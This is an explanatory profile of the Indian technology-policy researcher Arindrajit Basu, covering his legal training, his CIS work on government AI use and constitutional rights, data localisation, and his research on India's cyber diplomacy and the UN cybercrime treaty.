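# Arindrajit Basu: From Indian Law Training to Technology Policy Research

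## Who is Arindrajit Basu, and how did a lawyer come to work on technology policy?

Arindrajit Basu is an Indian lawyer and researcher who works on data governance, AI governance and cyber diplomacy. In cyber diplomacy, states negotiate rules of conduct in cyberspace, sometimes with companies and civil society. Basu studied law in Kolkata and Cambridge, then joined the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit that researches internet and technology policy, where he became Research Lead. He is now a doctoral candidate at Leiden University in the Netherlands and has been a consultant to the United Nations on digital technology and human rights. Most of his writing is about how governments use AI on their own citizens, what they demand of technology companies, and how they negotiate with one another over the internet.

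Two terms recur in that writing. Data governance means the rules on who may collect, hold, move, use and profit from data, such as a law requiring a payments company to keep its Indian records in India, or a hospital's duty to ask before it shares patient files. Digital sovereignty, a looser and more contested term, means the claim of a state or community to control its own data, digital infrastructure and technology rules. Governments invoke it against foreign technology companies, but also to justify tighter control of the internet at home. Basu is among its defenders. The profile of Basu on SDG Action, a site about the UN's development goals, lists an essay titled "Digital sovereignty can further human rights".

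### Two law degrees

Leiden University's profile of Basu lists two degrees, without years. The first is a BA LLB (Hons) from the National University of Juridical Sciences (NUJS) in Kolkata. NUJS is one of India's National Law Universities, which specialise in law, and was among the first to offer the degree as a five-year integrated course, according to WordDisk's *West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences*. Students take arts subjects such as history, politics and economics alongside law, whereas the older route required a separate first degree. The law subjects cover what an Indian advocate needs, including contract, crime, evidence and procedure, and the honours papers add some specialisation. Constitutional law is the most relevant to Basu's later subject. It teaches lawyers to test government measures against fundamental rights such as equality and free speech, and the same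 test applies when the measure is a piece of software.

Basu's second degree is an LLM in public international law from Cambridge. An LLM is a postgraduate degree, normally a year long, for people who already have a law degree. Public international law is the body of rules that binds states in their dealings with each other. It comes mainly from treaties and from long practice that states accept as law. No world parliament passes it, and few courts can compel a state to appear, so its specialists spend much of their time reading treaties closely and working out from what governments do and say which rules they have accepted. There is plenty of this work to do on cyberspace, because states broadly agree that international law applies there but disagree about how.

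### The Centre for Internet and Society

Basu was working with the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) by October 2018. That month, according to CIS's *CyFy 2018*, he and his colleague Swaraj Paul Barooah took part in CyFy, a conference in New Delhi run by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank.

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) was then about ten years old, with offices in Bengaluru and New Delhi. Its programmes included accessibility for people with disabilities, copyright, telecommunications and internet governance, the last of which covered privacy, free speech, cyber security and AI. Its *2018–2019 Annual Report* describes how it tried to influence policy. Researchers identified upcoming decisions and produced evidence to inform them. They hoped to be invited to join a government committee, or a multistakeholder one, where companies and civil society sit alongside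 officials. If an invitation was unlikely but the issue had popular appeal, CIS brought its research into public debate and gave it to campaigning organisations. If there was no campaign on an issue, the researchers went to the press, television and social media themselves, hoping policymakers would notice.

CIS also avoided taking institutional positions so that it could work with both activists and industry, so a view in a CIS paper is best read as the view of the people who signed it. Outside grants paid for much of the work. In 2018–19, about a third of the grant money came from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, and about a tenth came from the Hewlett Foundation, for cyber security. Smaller amounts came from Facebook's Indian business and the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits.

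The same annual report lists Basu as a consultant, with his first name misspelt. The list is headed by Elonnai Hickok, his co-author on the studies of AI in Indian government. His connection to CIS was closer than the title "consultant" suggests, since CIS had only ten staff, several of them in finance and administration, and many of the people who wrote its reports were among its 25 named consultants. His law degree was not unusual there either, as CIS took around 50 interns a year, mainly from Indian law schools and from universities abroad.

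During that first year, Basu, Hickok and Aditya Singh Chawla wrote *The Localisation Gambit*, a white paper on several Indian government proposals for data localisation, the requirement to store certain data, or a copy of it, inside the country it comes from. Much of the argument is legal, so a lawyer could contribute to it. It covers which instrument imposes the duty, whom it binds, and how it fits with India's other interests and commitments. With three colleagues, Basu also made a chart of the institutions and threats that shape Indian cyber security policy.

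Basu then wrote on a wider range of topics, according to the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) list of his posts. In February 2019 he posted a piece on the "marketplace of ideas", a phrase from free speech law, and in May one on whether the World Trade Organization would tackle the use of national security as a trump card in trade disputes. He posted "We need a better AI vision" in October. In February 2020 he posted the outline of a course on the law and politics of global governance, followed in April by CIS's comments on an early draft report from a UN working group on state behaviour in cyberspace. The author note in Rathi and Basu (2020), a report from November, describes him as a lawyer interested in the "geopolitics and constitutionality of technology". That fairly describes how his two degrees led to technology policy, since constitutional and international law raised questions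 about what states may do to their own citizens with new systems and what they may do to each other.

Basu held at least three further titles at CIS. Lawfare's profile lists him as a research manager, the Hinrich Foundation's as Research Lead, and EU Cyber Direct's as a Non-Resident Research Fellow. None of the three is dated, but he probably held them in that order, because a manager normally comes before a lead, and the biographies that mention his doctorate and his time as Research Lead put the CIS post in the past. As lead, he ran the research on India's cyber diplomacy and data governance strategy. A non-resident fellow keeps a connection with an organisation without holding a regular job there.

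The date of Basu's move from lead to fellow is less clear. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, has a page on the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) that shows him still there in March 2022, as co-author of a piece on whether cyber norms matter in real life. A second CIS list of his posts runs to 21 October 2022, with a piece on negotiating AI standards for the Indo-Pacific. He also co-wrote a policy paper on data governance in India and the European Union, which grew out of a workshop that CIS and two university centres held in January 2023. The CIS *Internet Governance* page dates the paper February 2024, but co-authorship does not show which post he held by then.

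### Leiden and the United Nations

Leiden University lists Basu as an external, self-funded PhD candidate at the Institute of Security and Global Affairs, part of its Faculty of Governance and Global Affairs. Dutch universities employ many doctoral researchers for the length of their projects, but external candidates have no such contract and often write their theses alongside other paid work. Basu's thesis is about "swing states", countries whose choices can tip the contest over the international order in cyberspace. The university gives no starting date for his PhD.

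Some of that other paid work has been for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), as a consultant on digitalisation and human rights. Datasphere's profile of Basu also lists a consultancy for the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights. The other biographies omit it, perhaps only because it was short or came after they were written. No start or end dates are published for either consultancy, but the contributor note in *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (Feldstein, Basu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the UNDP one was current in May 2025.

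### Fellowships and memberships

Basu is also affiliated with three organisations whose members mostly work elsewhere. The one with the longest public record is the Digital Democracy Network of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. Carnegie's *Digital Democracy Network* describes a group of thinkers and activists who work on technology and politics, produce original analysis and share knowledge between regions. Carnegie lists among its members the executive director of a pan-African digital rights organisation, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro and a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. According to *New Digital Dilemmas*, a 2023 collection by Feldstein, Alimardani and colleagues, support from the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation made the network possible, and the Ford Foundation and Open Society Foundations gave additional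 support.

In May 2021, before the network's first report came out, Basu, Irene Poetranto and Justin Lau published a piece for Carnegie on the UN's slow progress in securing cyberspace. Carnegie Endowment's *Issues on the Frontlines of Technology and Politics* (2021) followed that October. It was the network's first joint effort to describe the problems digital technology poses for governance, and it includes an essay by Basu on India's restriction of Chinese apps. He contributed again in 2023 and in May 2025. The 2025 collection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) contains ten essays on a world in which countries were turning from shared digital standards towards national control. In his essay, Basu values the network as a place to meet scholars and activists from other parts of the world and to learn lessons for one's own research and advocacy.

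New America, another Washington think tank, lists Basu as a Non-Resident Fellow in Planetary Politics, its programme on global governance and problems that cross borders.

The Datasphere fellowship is closer to his work on data. The Datasphere Initiative is a non-profit that works on how to govern data that moves between countries, and its fellowship programme connects more than forty people from different countries and professions. Basu's statement on its site calls for "inter-jurisdictional, interdisciplinary and evidence-based conversations" about these data flows.

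### Where Basu publishes

Basu has published much of his work outside academic journals. He has written for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security read by government lawyers, officials and academics, and for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asia-Pacific politics with a broader foreign policy audience. In a 2021 article for The Diplomat, he and Justin Sherman examined how decisions about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, would affect relations between India and the United States. The same year, he and Pranesh Prakash argued in The Hindu, a national newspaper, that India needed a clearer cyber security doctrine and more coherent institutions. The Centre for Internet and Society included both articles in a round-up.

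Datasphere lists Basu as a contributing editor of Directions, the blog of EU Cyber Direct, a project that supports the European Union's cyber diplomacy. The blog's natural audience is European diplomats and the researchers who advise them. The Observer Research Foundation, which organised the 2018 conference and addresses mainly Indian policymakers, now has an author page for him. South Asian Voices, an online platform for analysts of the region's security, published his assessment of cyber risks and resilience in India and Pakistan. Its author page describes him as a researcher and policy consultant on "tech and cyber geopolitics". He has also written an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI). According to CASI's author note, the article draws on two book chapters from 2023, so it dates from that year or later.

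### How current the biographies are

Different sites list different current jobs for Basu. Contributors usually submit these biographies, and editors seldom revise them after publication. The Lawfare and Hinrich Foundation profiles, which list him as a manager and then a lead at CIS, are clearly out of date. The newer biographies seem to share a common text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Carnegie Endowment, New America, ORF and SDG Action all give the Leiden faculty's name in the wrong order, as "Global Governance and Affairs", and so does the biography on Leiden's own site.

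The remaining differences are small. Carnegie and New America give the thesis subject as "Sovereignty and order contestation in cyberspace", while Leiden says it is about the swing states. The working title may have changed, or one version may be a shorter description. Leiden, Carnegie and New America describe the UNDP consultancy as current, but Datasphere says only that Basu has worked for the agency. Datasphere also lists him as a current fellow of CIS, while the other three mention only his former post there.

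Leiden still listed Basu as a PhD candidate in May 2026, and Carnegie still listed him as a PhD candidate and UNDP consultant in August 2026. Neither biography mentions a completed doctorate or a new post that year, but these pages change slowly and might not yet include a recent thesis defence or job move.

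## What did Basu and colleagues at CIS argue about AI in India?

Between 2018 and 2020, Basu and his colleagues at CIS wrote several papers on AI in India, most of them about the government's use of it. The papers predate ChatGPT and cover systems that match faces, sort records or forecast where something will happen, many of which existed only as plans. The researchers mainly argued that a police force or school system acting on a computer's advice must still respect people's rights under the Indian Constitution.

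Elonnai Hickok, Basu's co-author on the 2018 papers, was then chief operating officer of CIS and led its work on privacy, surveillance and cyber security, according to her speaker biography, *Elonnai Hickok*, from Privacy Conference 2018. She later became a non-resident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. By December 2025 she was Managing Director of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, according to an interview with her by GNI (2025).

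### The 2018 report on AI in government

In September 2018 CIS posted a working draft by Basu and Hickok (2018), *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*. It covers five areas: law enforcement, education, defence, judicial decision-making and the "discharge of government functions", which includes farming advice and online public services. Basu and Hickok found no sign that Indian courts were using AI to make decisions, so their material on judges comes from the United States.

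Shweta Mohandas and Anamika Kundu mapped the companies, agencies, funders and researchers involved. They found 25 government initiatives and 15 users of AI, but the counts are rough. The text gives the number of developers as 38 in one sentence and 35 in the next. Amber Sinha, Pranav M B and Vishnu Ramachandran edited the text.

To describe how AI was being used, Basu and Hickok relied on press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles, and hoped to add first-hand information later. These sources show what officials and vendors have announced, but are much less reliable on whether a system works or was ever switched on. The draft repeats, in the future tense, a 2017 press forecast that five states would have predictive policing by March 2018, although that date had passed six months earlier.

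Basu and Hickok distinguished AI from automation by saying that AI replaces the brain and automation replaces the muscles. They classed a tool that repeats a task or the same decision as automation, and a system that learns and makes decisions requiring intelligence as AI. They did not apply this distinction strictly, and their examples include Daksh, a bomb-disposal robot that soldiers steer by remote control, and EkStep, a learning platform that they thought would benefit from AI in the future. The draft is therefore a better guide to what the Indian government hoped to do with AI than to what it was already doing.

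They identified three trends. Adoption was uneven, with Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka ahead of other states in education and agriculture. Private companies were building most of the technology, under contract or in partnership with the government. Most of the systems under discussion were already running in the United States, Britain or China, so India had a chance to study the problems there before buying the same tools.

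Delhi's Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System is one of the more developed examples. The police built it with the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO). The software uses information from calls to the Dial 100 emergency line to locate incidents on ISRO's satellite images, and a clustering algorithm groups nearby incidents into "hot spots". The police mapped crime every 15 days, and senior officers passed the reports up to the police chiefs, who could send officers where the software predicted crime. The police could also examine data on offenders, victims and witnesses who had been within a certain distance of a crime.

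The records are incomplete because they include only the crimes that people report or the police notice. Basu and Hickok draw on Cathy O'Neil, an American writer on algorithms, to distinguish crimes that people usually report wherever they happen, such as murder and assault, from those that tend to come to light only when an officer is nearby, such as vandalism and drug possession. If the police patrol a hot spot more heavily, they will find more minor offences there, and the next map will mark it as a hot spot again. The police may then count those extra offences as proof that the forecast was right. Delhi's reliance on calls from the public may weaken this loop, since people can phone from a street with no patrol, but the police also drew on a dozen crime databases. According to the draft, nobody had yet assessed how criminals in India responded to predictive policing.

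Basu and Hickok mainly recommended avoiding a "one-size-fits-all" approach. They proposed deciding how much freedom a system should have by asking whether it predicts human behaviour, how much harm a mistake could do, and who uses it. A state agent using software on other people calls for more caution than a farmer getting a weather alert. By these criteria, Delhi's system needs strict control, with a person always making the final decision, while the government could leave much more of the weather service to the software.

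They also wanted departments to assess each system's impact and invite public comments, and standard contracts to hold private developers to constitutional standards. They suggested a permanent committee to review the government's algorithms, though they knew of no precedent and worried that too much review would bring back the bureaucracy that AI was meant to reduce. They thought it might be wise to fund education, farming, health and public services before policing and defence, where mistakes are harder to reverse. They presented all this as high-level advice that needed further research.

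### Advice to policymakers

Nine days before the draft appeared, Sinha, Hickok and Basu (2018) published *AI in India*, a policy agenda based on CIS's case studies of health, banking, manufacturing and government. They asked for a privacy law that would bind both the state and companies. They also wanted rules on disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or system disproportionately harms one group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a lender that turns down applicants from a certain neighbourhood might in practice exclude a caste or religion. They argued that the government should check whether a sector's existing rules, such as those for banks or medical devices, already covered a problem before writing new ones. They also proposed regular audits and stricter rules for "safety-critical" uses, in which they included health, transport, and some defence and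 police work.

In July 2020 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, released a draft paper on responsible AI. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon welcomed it as the first Indian policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights. They thought it left some important distinctions unclear, such as the one between a system's users and the people it affects. It seemed to define a "user" as anyone using a system, but the user of police facial recognition is an officer, and the people affected are those in front of the camera. They also wanted contracts with private developers to specify who is liable, how often audits take place, and whether a developer might have to reveal source code in court.

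Their strongest proposal was that NITI Aayog consider a moratorium on AI where the potential for harm was high and nobody could yet predict the effects, including in policing and the courts. This went further than the 2018 draft, which would have allowed predictive policing under human control. NITI Aayog published its principles in February 2021 and grounded them in the Constitution, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes. The 2020 draft had already grounded them this way, so the constitutional basis is not evidence that CIS changed the outcome.

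### The constitutional argument

"We need a better AI vision", an essay Basu (2019) wrote for the magazine Fountain Ink, helps explain the welcome for the 2020 paper. In it, he complained that India's AI policies barely addressed constitutional rights. But he praised the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which NITI Aayog had published in 2018, for its "AI+X" approach. The approach is to start with an existing process, X, find out what is wrong with it, and then ask what AI could add.

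His good example was a sowing service in Andhra Pradesh. Farmers lacked reliable weather information, so Microsoft and a crop research institute used machine learning to estimate the best sowing date and sent it by text message, because few farmers had smartphones. NITI Aayog reported that yields rose by 10 to 30 per cent. His bad example was a draft rule that would have required online platforms to use automated tools to find and remove unlawful content. The ministry had not considered the cost, whether the tools worked in Indian languages, or how users could appeal.

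Basu also criticised the finance ministry's 2019 Economic Survey, which treated personal data held by the government as a public good once the names were removed. The survey also proposed linking several databases, which may make people identifiable even if they are anonymous in each one. The National Strategy discussed privacy and ethics but did not tie them to rights that citizens could enforce. Basu tried to make that connection using three parts of Indian constitutional law.

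Articles 14 to 18 of the Constitution deal with equality, and Article 15(1) forbids the state to discriminate on grounds such as religion, caste and sex. The Supreme Court had mostly concentrated on those grounds, so a system that never receives a person's caste might seem lawful even if it uses information closely related to caste. Basu gives the example of a car insurer that charges more in areas with narrow streets, where scratches are more likely. In American inner cities, where many residents belong to ethnic minorities, the postcode can stand in for race.

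To bring such cases within the law, Basu followed the constitutional scholar Gautam Bhatia in relying on *N.M. Thomas*, a 1970s Supreme Court case on promotions in public employment. Kerala had given clerks from disadvantaged castes and tribes extra time to pass the tests for promotion, and the court upheld the policy. In his opinion, Justice Mathew judged inequality by a measure's effects, regardless of its motive. Basu concluded that any Indian law on AI discrimination should cover disparate impact, so that developers would have to consider the harm a well-meant system could do.

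One case about public jobs, which Basu himself calls an exception, is a narrow basis for a rule about software. The essay leaves out a more direct authority that Basu and Hickok cited in the 2018 draft. In January 2018, the Delhi High Court explicitly read indirect discrimination into the Constitution in a case against Northern Railway. The Supreme Court recognised the idea in 2021 in *Nitisha v. Union of India*, a case brought by women army officers, so Basu's reading of the law has stronger support now than when he wrote.

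Basu bases the duty to explain AI decisions on Article 21 of India's Constitution, which allows the state to take away life or personal liberty only through a procedure established by law. In *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978), a case about the government impounding Gandhi's passport and refusing to give reasons, the Supreme Court held that the procedure must also be "fair, just and reasonable". If no one can say why an AI system marked a person as dangerous, that person cannot show that it was wrong, and a court cannot tell whether the decision was arbitrary.

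Basu wants developers to be able to explain how particular factors lead to particular kinds of outcome. He does not ask for complete transparency, since publishing the code would help few of the people affected; most could not read it. In the joint 2018 work, Basu and Hickok describe one way to do this without opening the "black box", by changing one factor, such as a person's age, and seeing whether the result changes. They also limit the constitutional argument to serious cases. An opaque policing system may violate Article 21, but a student using an opaque learning program might have to rely on a civil claim or a request under India's right to information law.

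The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2016. Eric Loomis had been arrested as the driver in a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, rated him high-risk. He argued that the company's secrecy kept him from checking the score, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool improperly used gender. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the information because it came from public records and his own answers, that the judge had not relied on the score alone, and that using gender was acceptable if it made the score more accurate.

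Basu thought the judges had ignored "social realities". Loomis could check whether a form gave his age correctly, but he could not check COMPAS's data on the groups it compared him with, or how much weight it gave his age. This is the stronger part of the criticism, because it follows from the company's secrecy. Basu also doubted that judges would use their discretion to correct unfair scores, but he cites no study of how judges behave. The ruling does not bind Indian courts, but it was a warning about what they might accept. The risk could be greater in India, because Indian judges have no clear sentencing guidelines and a tool could introduce irrelevant factors, as Basu and Hickok had pointed out.

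**Privacy.** In *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Basu sets out three conditions that any state intrusion on it must meet: it must have a basis in law, be necessary for a clearly defined state purpose, and be proportionate, meaning that the method fits the purpose and restricts rights as little as possible.

Basu names the Punjab Artificial Intelligence System (PAIS) as a cause for concern but does not take it through the conditions one by one. The Punjab police commissioned it from Staqu, a start-up, to search digitised criminal records. As Basu and Hickok describe it, an officer photographs a suspect with a phone, an app compares the picture with stored photographs, and the suspect's criminal history arrives within minutes. Here is how the test would apply:

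- **Law:** A contract with Staqu is not enough. Punjab could point to older legislation that let police photograph prisoners, but permission to keep a photograph does not obviously include permission to run a facial search on anyone an officer stops.
- **Necessity:** "Fighting crime" is too vague to be a clearly defined purpose. Finding people wanted for named serious offences would probably be specific enough.
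- **Proportionality:** A database limited to people with outstanding warrants is easier to defend than one that includes everyone who was ever a suspect. The police would also need to justify keeping photographs of people whom a court had acquitted, and show that false matches were rare.

Whether PAIS passes the proportionality test depends heavily on who is in its database. Basu objected to collecting large amounts of data on "all suspected criminals", which he said creates a "presumption of criminality" and may discourage people from exercising their democratic freedoms. If that description is accurate, PAIS would probably fail, while a smaller system under a specific law might pass.

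### Private companies and missing evidence

This argument works best against the state. Basu explains that under Article 12, a person can go to court over a violation of fundamental rights when the state is carrying out a public function. Punjab therefore remains responsible for what its police do with Staqu's software, even though they hired a private company. But a borrower who got an unfair score from CreditVidya, a Hyderabad start-up Basu mentions that scored first-time borrowers for large banks, could not simply bring the same constitutional claim against the company. Basu and Hickok described the courts' views on applying fundamental rights to private parties as "fractured at best".

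Basu proposed legislation, through which Parliament could require companies to meet constitutional standards. There are constitutional reasons for such a law across a large part of the economy, but Parliament still has to pass one. In July 2019 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a member of Parliament, had suggested a law against algorithmic discrimination similar to a bill in the US Senate.

Basu acknowledged that the evidence was also thin. Most case studies of algorithmic discrimination came from Western countries, including those in the well-known books by Virginia Eubanks and Safiya Noble, and his own examples of bias were mainly American. He called for public studies of Indian pilot projects to find out whether seemingly neutral factors were shutting out certain communities, whether the data represented the population, and who was writing the code. He also thought that automated lending, with proper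 safeguards, might treat informal workers more fairly, since Indian banks already tended to assume they were bad borrowers.

The lack of Indian data matters less for police systems, because the government has to justify an intrusion on privacy whether or not anyone has measured discrimination. It matters more for a law on private lending or hiring, because Parliament would have to decide which practices to forbid without knowing how common they are.

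### What India has decided since

Basu wanted a law whose strictness varied with the imbalance of power and the threat to human dignity. India still has no general AI law. In July 2025 the IT ministry set up a committee to draft a framework using existing laws, according to PIB, the government's press office. The ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines that November. They contain seven principles and rely on current statutes and sector regulators, according to the law firm JSA's note *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025). This approach fits Basu's objection to uniform rules but leaves out the new law he asked for. The police also have no regulator comparable to the central bank.

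The government has since moved closer to legislation. Kumar reported in July 2026 that the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, thought India might need a dedicated law (*Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

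It is too early to know whether a law would distinguish between uses of AI. In October, Vaishnaw named safety and deepfakes as his priorities, with industry taking the main responsibility, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Basu's essay focused more on what the state itself might do with AI.

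## How did research on India's diplomacy lead to a doctorate on order in cyberspace?

While writing about AI at CIS, Basu also studied how India dealt with foreign technology companies and other governments. Much of this work was about data localisation, a policy India defended firmly in trade talks. But its diplomats took few positions of their own in UN discussions of how states should behave in cyberspace. Basu tried to explain this difference, and his doctorate addresses a broader version of the problem.

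### Keeping data in India

If someone in Pune pays with a card from an American network, the company could keep its only record of the payment in Virginia unless a localisation rule prevents it. The Leap Blog's *Data localisation in India* (2019) describes two kinds of rule. Exclusive retention requires the company to keep the record only on Indian servers. Data mirroring is less strict, requiring at least one copy in India but allowing others abroad.

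India's central bank issued a circular on localising payments data in April 2018. A draft privacy bill, a draft e-commerce policy and draft rules for online pharmacies would have extended localisation to much more of the economy. In *India's Role in Global Cyber Policy Formulation*, Basu (2019) identified two reasons for the policy. The first was that Indian investigators had to rely on slow government-to-government requests to get evidence stored in the United States, whereas an Indian order can reach a server in India more directly. The second was that American companies collected data from Indians, analysed it mostly in the United States and kept the profits.

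Officials also hoped that local data would help Indian AI companies and protect Indians from foreign surveillance. For the white paper *The Localisation Gambit*, Basu, Hickok and Chawla, in *Unpacking policy moves for sovereign control of data in India*, looked at 18 countries with localisation rules and at the public statements of 52 companies, politicians and other interested parties. They suggested other ways to reach several of the government's goals:

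| Goal | Alternative to localisation |
|---|---|
| Give police access to data | Negotiate access with other countries |
| Tax companies with no office in India | Levy a tax on their Indian business |
| Protect undersea cables | Build defence alliances to guard them |
| Weaken the hold of Facebook and Google | Enforce competition law |

Basu's objections were mostly practical. Data centres are expensive, and companies might pass the cost on to customers or stay out of India. Every extra copy of the data also gives attackers another place to break in. Local storage might keep out foreign spies, but it does not prevent surveillance by the Indian state, so the white paper raised the question of whether India's own safeguards were adequate. The policy had also annoyed the US government, which reportedly considered limiting skilled-worker visas for countries that required localisation.

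Smaller Indian companies and foreign ones opposed the rules, which were meant to curb big American companies. Large Indian companies such as Reliance and Paytm supported the rules, as did China's Alibaba, which already had storage in India. Basu thought this might be because they could afford data centres and would benefit from the cost to their foreign competitors. The rules could therefore end up protecting large Indian companies.

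Basu and his co-authors still recommended compulsory localisation for critical sectors, such as defence and payments. They would have let other data go to countries that protected it as well as India did and agreed to share Indians' data with Indian police under Indian criminal procedure. Both conditions were difficult to meet. India had no general privacy law in 2019 to compare with other countries' protections, and few governments would readily let another country's law decide when they hand over data.

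According to *Data securitisation*, an article on India's data policy, the government softened its economic localisation rules because of lobbying by foreign governments, multinational companies and their local allies. India's geopolitically motivated measures against Chinese companies were more successful.

### India's silence at the UN

Basu's work on international rules began around the same time. Hickok and Basu's memo *Conceptualizing an International Security Regime for Cyberspace* came out of a research round run by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. The commission, an international group of experts, chose the winning proposals in January 2018.

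At the UN, states discussed the subject in two main forums. The Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) had a small, rotating membership, while the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) was open to every UN member. Neither could bind states, but they produced voluntary norms, such as one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure, which includes power grids and hospitals. Basu, Poetranto and Lau (2021) wrote in *The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace* that disagreements had hampered these efforts and left the root causes of instability in place.

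India had sat on four of the first five expert groups, but by 2019 Basu could find only two broad public statements of its position. He wanted the government to explain how it thought international law applied to cyberspace, including when a state may defend itself against a cyber attack. He argued that a clear position could help deter attackers and would let India lead other emerging economies. He also noticed that Indian ministries contradicted one another on internet governance. The foreign ministry wanted governments to make the rules, while other departments sometimes favoured a multistakeholder approach.

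In *Will India negotiate in cyberspace?* (December 2020), Basu and Karthik Nachiappan, who studies Indian diplomacy, again urged India to take a stand. The two had already presented a paper at a conference of the Hague Program for Cyber Norms, which is based at the Leiden institute where Basu is now a doctoral candidate. His work on India had therefore put him in touch with Leiden by then.

Basu's chapter on India's "passive" multistakeholder cyber diplomacy appeared in 2023 as one of several country studies in *Building an International Cybersecurity Regime*, edited by Johnstone, Sukumar and Trachtman. The book is about how companies, experts and civil society take part in cyber diplomacy. A shorter essay he published in January 2024 draws on two of his 2023 chapters and probably makes much the same argument.

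In *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement*, Basu (2024) asked why India said so little despite having so much at stake. India had voted for competing resolutions from Russia and the United States. It accepted that international law applies in cyberspace but did not explain how. It spoke up mainly on less controversial subjects, such as securing supply chains, and proposed a UN portal where countries could share information and training.

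Basu explained this with three factors from Nachiappan's research: a country's strategic interests, how well its bureaucracy works together, and pressure from groups outside government. Voluntary norms were unlikely to stop attacks on Indian power grids, so the government preferred joint exercises and agreements with particular partners. Ministries had little to gain, so they put little effort into a common position. Indian companies and campaigners were busy with domestic laws, and hardly anyone pressed the government to say more.

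India behaved very differently at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where agreements are binding. In 2019 it refused to sign the Osaka Declaration, which launched talks on digital trade rules, and its ministries defended localisation together. Companies and campaigners also had good reason to lobby, because a trade deal could change Indian law. All three of Basu's factors favour the same outcome in this case, so the comparison supports his explanation as a whole but cannot show which factor mattered most.

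An outside analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment in March 2025 partly supports Basu on the bureaucracy. It found that the foreign ministry leads India's cyber diplomacy, but the most important institutions for cyber strategy are elsewhere in the government. It put more emphasis on how Narendra Modi's administration understands the national interest.

By 2024, Basu had become more sympathetic to India's silence. He still thought India was giving up a chance to shape global rules, but he also saw that avoiding commitments left it room to manoeuvre. For example, India had restricted Chinese suppliers of 5G equipment after a border clash in 2020 without having to fit the decision into a doctrine about the internet.

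### The doctoral subject

According to Leiden University, Basu's thesis is about how global "swing states" engage with "the international order in cyberspace", while New America's description puts sovereignty first. In 2019, Basu had already called India a "digital decider", much the same idea as a swing state, and in 2024 he used the term for Indonesia too.

An international order is the set of rules, institutions and expectations that govern how states deal with one another. In cyberspace, it covers who may move data across borders, when states may spy or attack, what counts as a crime online, and whether companies have a say in the rules. Data governance is therefore only one part of the thesis.

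Leiden lists three publications by Basu, none from 2026. Only the chapter on India is about a swing state. The other two are articles about the great powers' attempts to shape order in cyberspace, which Basu wrote with Arun Sukumar, a scholar of international relations who co-edited the 2023 book. Sukumar was an assistant professor at Leiden and had moved to Ashoka University in India by March 2025. In *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) had studied how much of cyber security governance rests on informal agreements. Sukumar and Basu build on that idea in both articles, examining why some states want binding rules and others avoid them.

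### China, Russia and the cybercrime treaty

For more than twenty years Russia had sought a binding UN treaty on cyber security, and Western governments had refused. In 2019 it won a General Assembly vote to negotiate one on cybercrime instead. The Council of Europe already had a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, but neither Russia nor China had signed it.

Sukumar and Basu (2024) studied these negotiations in *Back to the territorial state* to find out what kind of order China and Russia wanted. They compared six negotiating documents, two of which showed the changes each government wanted to the draft, and reviewed recorded speeches from February 2022 to September 2023. They concluded that the two countries were using a crime treaty to challenge the "liberal cyber order", in which data moves freely and companies and civil society help make the rules.

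Some proposals would have restricted Western spying and cyber operations. Russia wanted to criminalise software that could interfere with critical information systems, even if it only copied information. China wanted to forbid states from bypassing network security and collecting data stored abroad, where local law prohibits this. Other proposals would have given governments more power over people and companies. Russia tried to delete a clause that let states refuse to help with political prosecutions. Both countries wanted to punish companies that provide a service intending it to be used for a crime, which Sukumar and Basu thought could threaten secure messaging apps.

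China gave up on more of its proposals than Russia did. Sukumar and Basu suggest that China has more to lose economically and preferred a weaker treaty to none. They also suggest that the proposals covered only what states do, leaving both governments free to use private hackers. That fits China's proposal on data collection, but Russia's would have required countries to criminalise making harmful software, which private hackers also do.

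The article is more convincing about what the two governments wanted than about how much danger the existing order was in. In September 2023, only Iran, Belarus, Burkina Faso, Venezuela and Egypt backed the proposals on critical infrastructure. Brazil, Ghana and Kenya were among the many countries that opposed removing the safeguards on legal assistance. The article's table of responses does not list India as supporting or opposing any proposal. The study cannot trace the final bargaining because closed meetings left no public record and later drafts no longer showed which country wanted which change.

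Sukumar and Basu discussed the work at a seminar that the think tank CSEP hosted in Delhi in March 2025. According to CSEP's summary, *The UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025), one participant doubted that proposals with so little support could threaten the whole order. Another thought India's real position was closer to Russia's than to America's. The speakers said India's neutrality might reflect both a broad view of sovereignty and a wish to stay close to the West.

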